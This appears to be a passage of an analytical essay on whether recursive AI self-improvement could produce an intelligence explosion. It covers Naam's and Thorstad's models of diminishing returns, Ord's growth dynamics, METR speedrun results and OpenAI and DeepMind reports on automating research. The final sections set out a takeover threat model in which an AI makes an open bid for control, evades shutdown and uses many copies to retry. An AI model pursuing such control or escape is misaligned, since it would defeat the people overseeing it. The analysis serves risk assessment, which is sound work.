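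Gwern also considers achievements that require several things to go right. If a plan needs ten independent steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole plan works 35% of the time. Raising each step to 99% raises the total to 90%. But suppose one step depends on a fact the planner can't discover and works only half the time. If the other nine each work 90% of the time, the plan works 19% of the time, and perfecting all nine would raise this only to 50%.

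Missing information can also prevent errors from averaging out. If the hospital that couldn't rank its two treatments had guessed wrong, it would have given every patient the worse treatment. A small advantage compounds reliably when there are many rounds, failures are survivable and errors in different rounds are largely independent.

### Naam's model of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would be a search for better AI designs in which each success improves the searcher. The novelist Ramez Naam argued against the idea in two guest posts for Charlie Stross. *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling 2014) praises the posts and then tries to rebut them. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. On that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it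 could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

The 70% figure follows if a designer of ability N can build an AI of ability √N. A designer of ability 2 can then build one of ability 1.41, about 70% of 2. But by the same rule, the original team, with ability 1, could only have built an AI of ability 1, so the rule doesn't explain how the team built one of ability 2.

Naam's second post starts from the assumption that it did. A designer of ability 1 can create an AI of ability 2, where ability means skill at AI research. In a simple version of this model, reaching ability N takes N^d units of work, and a designer's output is proportional to its ability. A designer of ability N can then build an AI of ability

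2 × N^(1/d).

With d = 2, successive AIs have abilities of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4 without ever passing it.

| How difficulty grows (d) | Highest ability the series approaches, where the human team is 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | No limit: ability doubles every generation |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 |

Naam concludes that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. In this version, the series levels off whenever d is above 1, but if d is 1.1, it levels off at about two thousand times the team's ability. Gwern likewise argues, in general terms, that improvement doesn't have to continue forever to matter, because it would end somewhere above the human level.

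Gwern adds that an AI needn't build a successor worse than itself, because it could copy itself. The model also assumes that every generation has the same computing resources. With d = 2, ability could still double each time if the resources grew. Going from 2 to 4 would take twice the computation of the original project, and going from 512 to 1,024 would take 512 times the original amount. An AI might obtain some of this computation by earning money or finding more efficient methods. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, and for now people decide who can use them.

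Human evolution is an example of diminishing returns with enormous effects. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as cats. Gwern doubts that the extra neurons brought a proportional gain in intelligence, yet humans have transformed the planet. They did so partly through accumulated culture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better brain.

### Do good ideas become harder to find?

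The philosopher David Thorstad expects AI to keep getting harder to improve. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

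Thorstad's main example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues, whose figures he cites, estimate that research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the start. The period contains 21 or 22 doublings, so each one took about 14% more effort than the last.

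Even if each doubling of computer speed took 14% more work than the last, that wouldn't stop an explosion if each doubling also produced twice as much research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and so speed themselves up. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. With the extra 14% of work per doubling, the total is about 4.7 years. In the terms used earlier for Kruel's argument, the searcher's reach doubles while the distance to the next discovery grows by 14%.

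No real process would follow this model for long. Ord shows that growth through separate rounds of improvement can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per round shrinks towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely. If each round doubled capability but took at least three months, capability could grow no more than 16-fold in a year. He warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because a decade of AI progress would happen every year and safety research and society's ability to respond might not keep up.

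The model also assumes that faster computers make proportionally better researchers, which Thorstad disputes. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in 50 years, but it is implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. A 2018 blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, made a similar argument about chess. Exponential growth in computing power had brought only a steady rise in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. The post argued that if designing machines is like chess, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly.

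As Ord points out, however, the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in those odds. Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on how much faster a better AI finds the next improvement, which chess ratings don't measure.

Another reply to the comparison with fishing is that each discovery makes others possible. Cheap gene sequencing, for example, let biologists investigate questions that nobody could have investigated in the 1950s. If researchers move to new fields, ideas can become scarcer in every old field without slowing research as a whole. Figures for a single kind of output, such as transistors per chip, can't show whether this happens.

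METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, found little sign that improvements were getting harder to find in one small field, the NanoGPT speedrun, where programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since January 2025, successive records have brought similar percentage gains, and the human effort behind each one seems to have stayed about the same. A gain of one percentage point takes roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,400. METR found this stability somewhat surprising. The estimate relies on interviews with two contributors and a language model's judgments.

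### What the AI companies report

METR also let AI agents attempt the speedrun. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements, while the apparent gains of two older models disappeared when METR retested them.

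The agents seem to have exhausted the kinds of improvement they could find, while people kept finding others. Agents like these could save researchers money but couldn't sustain an intelligence explosion by themselves. Newer models may do better, since the leading models' computing-time advantage over experts has grown quickly in TasteVal.

AI companies use newer models with much larger budgets. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human research work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for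 writing the software that runs trained models.

People still supplied most of the main ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one researcher credited OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, with key insights. Another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

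OpenAI's researchers used 11 times as much agent labour in October as in May, but overall progress has not accelerated nearly as much. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but the two cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

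*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind report that also found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of code changes. After 1 April, DeepMind's internal capability index rose by 0.118 points per month, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. At about the same time, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.

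These figures are evidence against an explosion already well under way by October, but capability indexes lag behind research. A model released that month partly reflects work from earlier in the year, when agents did much less. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will become explosive, because the returns to research may change later.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, and perhaps the supply of computing power, to become the main constraints. Thorstad similarly argues that if nine tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. That limit would rule out many of the more extreme scenarios but still allow the tenfold speed-up that Ord considers dangerous.

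### Prediction and chaos

A plan that depends on the outside world also depends on predictions. Forecasting contests can compare AI systems with people on the same questions, but a near tie with professional forecasters would be hard to interpret. Both groups might be near the limit of what anyone can predict, or the AI systems might be matching people only briefly before surpassing them, as chess programs once did.

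Forecasting contests mostly test whether people can predict what will happen, but a planner must also predict what would happen if somebody did something new. A forecaster can be accurate about ordinary events and still not know how a government would react to an action nobody has tried.

In chaotic systems, such as the weather, tiny errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is a thousand times its original size, the forecast is useful for about ten days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend this to 20 days, and a million times as accurate to 30. A more intelligent forecaster can make better use of the measurements but can't supply details that nobody measured. Ord lists chaotic systems, along with situations that involve other agents, as cases that even an optimal reasoner might be unable to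 predict.

A planner may not need a long forecast. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict its position a minute later but can keep it upright by correcting each small tilt. This takes only very short forecasts, constant feedback and enough strength to move the broom. An AI system steering a chaotic situation would similarly need current information and the power to intervene repeatedly.

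### What can be practised and what must work first time

In some parts of a catastrophe scenario, an AI system would get quick, clear feedback, and most failures would have only minor consequences. It could practise writing software, test improvements to small AI models or try ways of earning money online. Small advantages can compound under these conditions, which are also where AI has done best so far.

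Other parts might allow only one attempt. An open bid for control would alert people, who could shut down the system's computers and search for copies. The system could rehearse in a simulation, but it would not know how accurately the simulation represented its opponents. It would face a similar problem with any physical process that nobody had tried at full scale.

Developers would also have to succeed the first time. They can test safeguards on weaker systems, but they can't safely find out whether they would hold against a system that might defeat them.

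Having to succeed on the first attempt is less of an obstacle to catastrophe when many systems, or many people using them, make independent attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%. Early failures might make later attempts harder, but only if defenders notice them and have time to respond.

If Kruel is right that intelligence can't produce new ideas at will, an intelligence explosion should stall whenever AI research needs a new concept, however quickly agents do the engineering. A system also couldn't reliably invent an unprecedented weapon or strategy. But this offers little reassurance about plans that combine known methods, and an attacker with thousands of copies would have more chances to find a new idea by luck.

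Yudkowsky's view implies that a system with superior search skill will also do better at steps it can't practice. A much more capable system could learn from records, simulations and related tasks, and then succeed at its first real attempt far more often than a person would. It might also use an option that defenders had never considered. On this view, AI should become as good at open-ended research as it is at scored tasks as models improve, and AI forecasters should do much better than human professionals wherever events are predictable enough.

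If data and experiments limit the pace of progress, AI should improve fastest in software and mathematics, and more slowly where Amodei's limiting factors apply. Adding research agents should bring smaller and smaller gains unless computing power also grows. The earliest dangers would come from what software can do by itself, and from systems that people have already given money, laboratories or authority. Plans that required new physical experiments would take longer, giving people more time to discover them.
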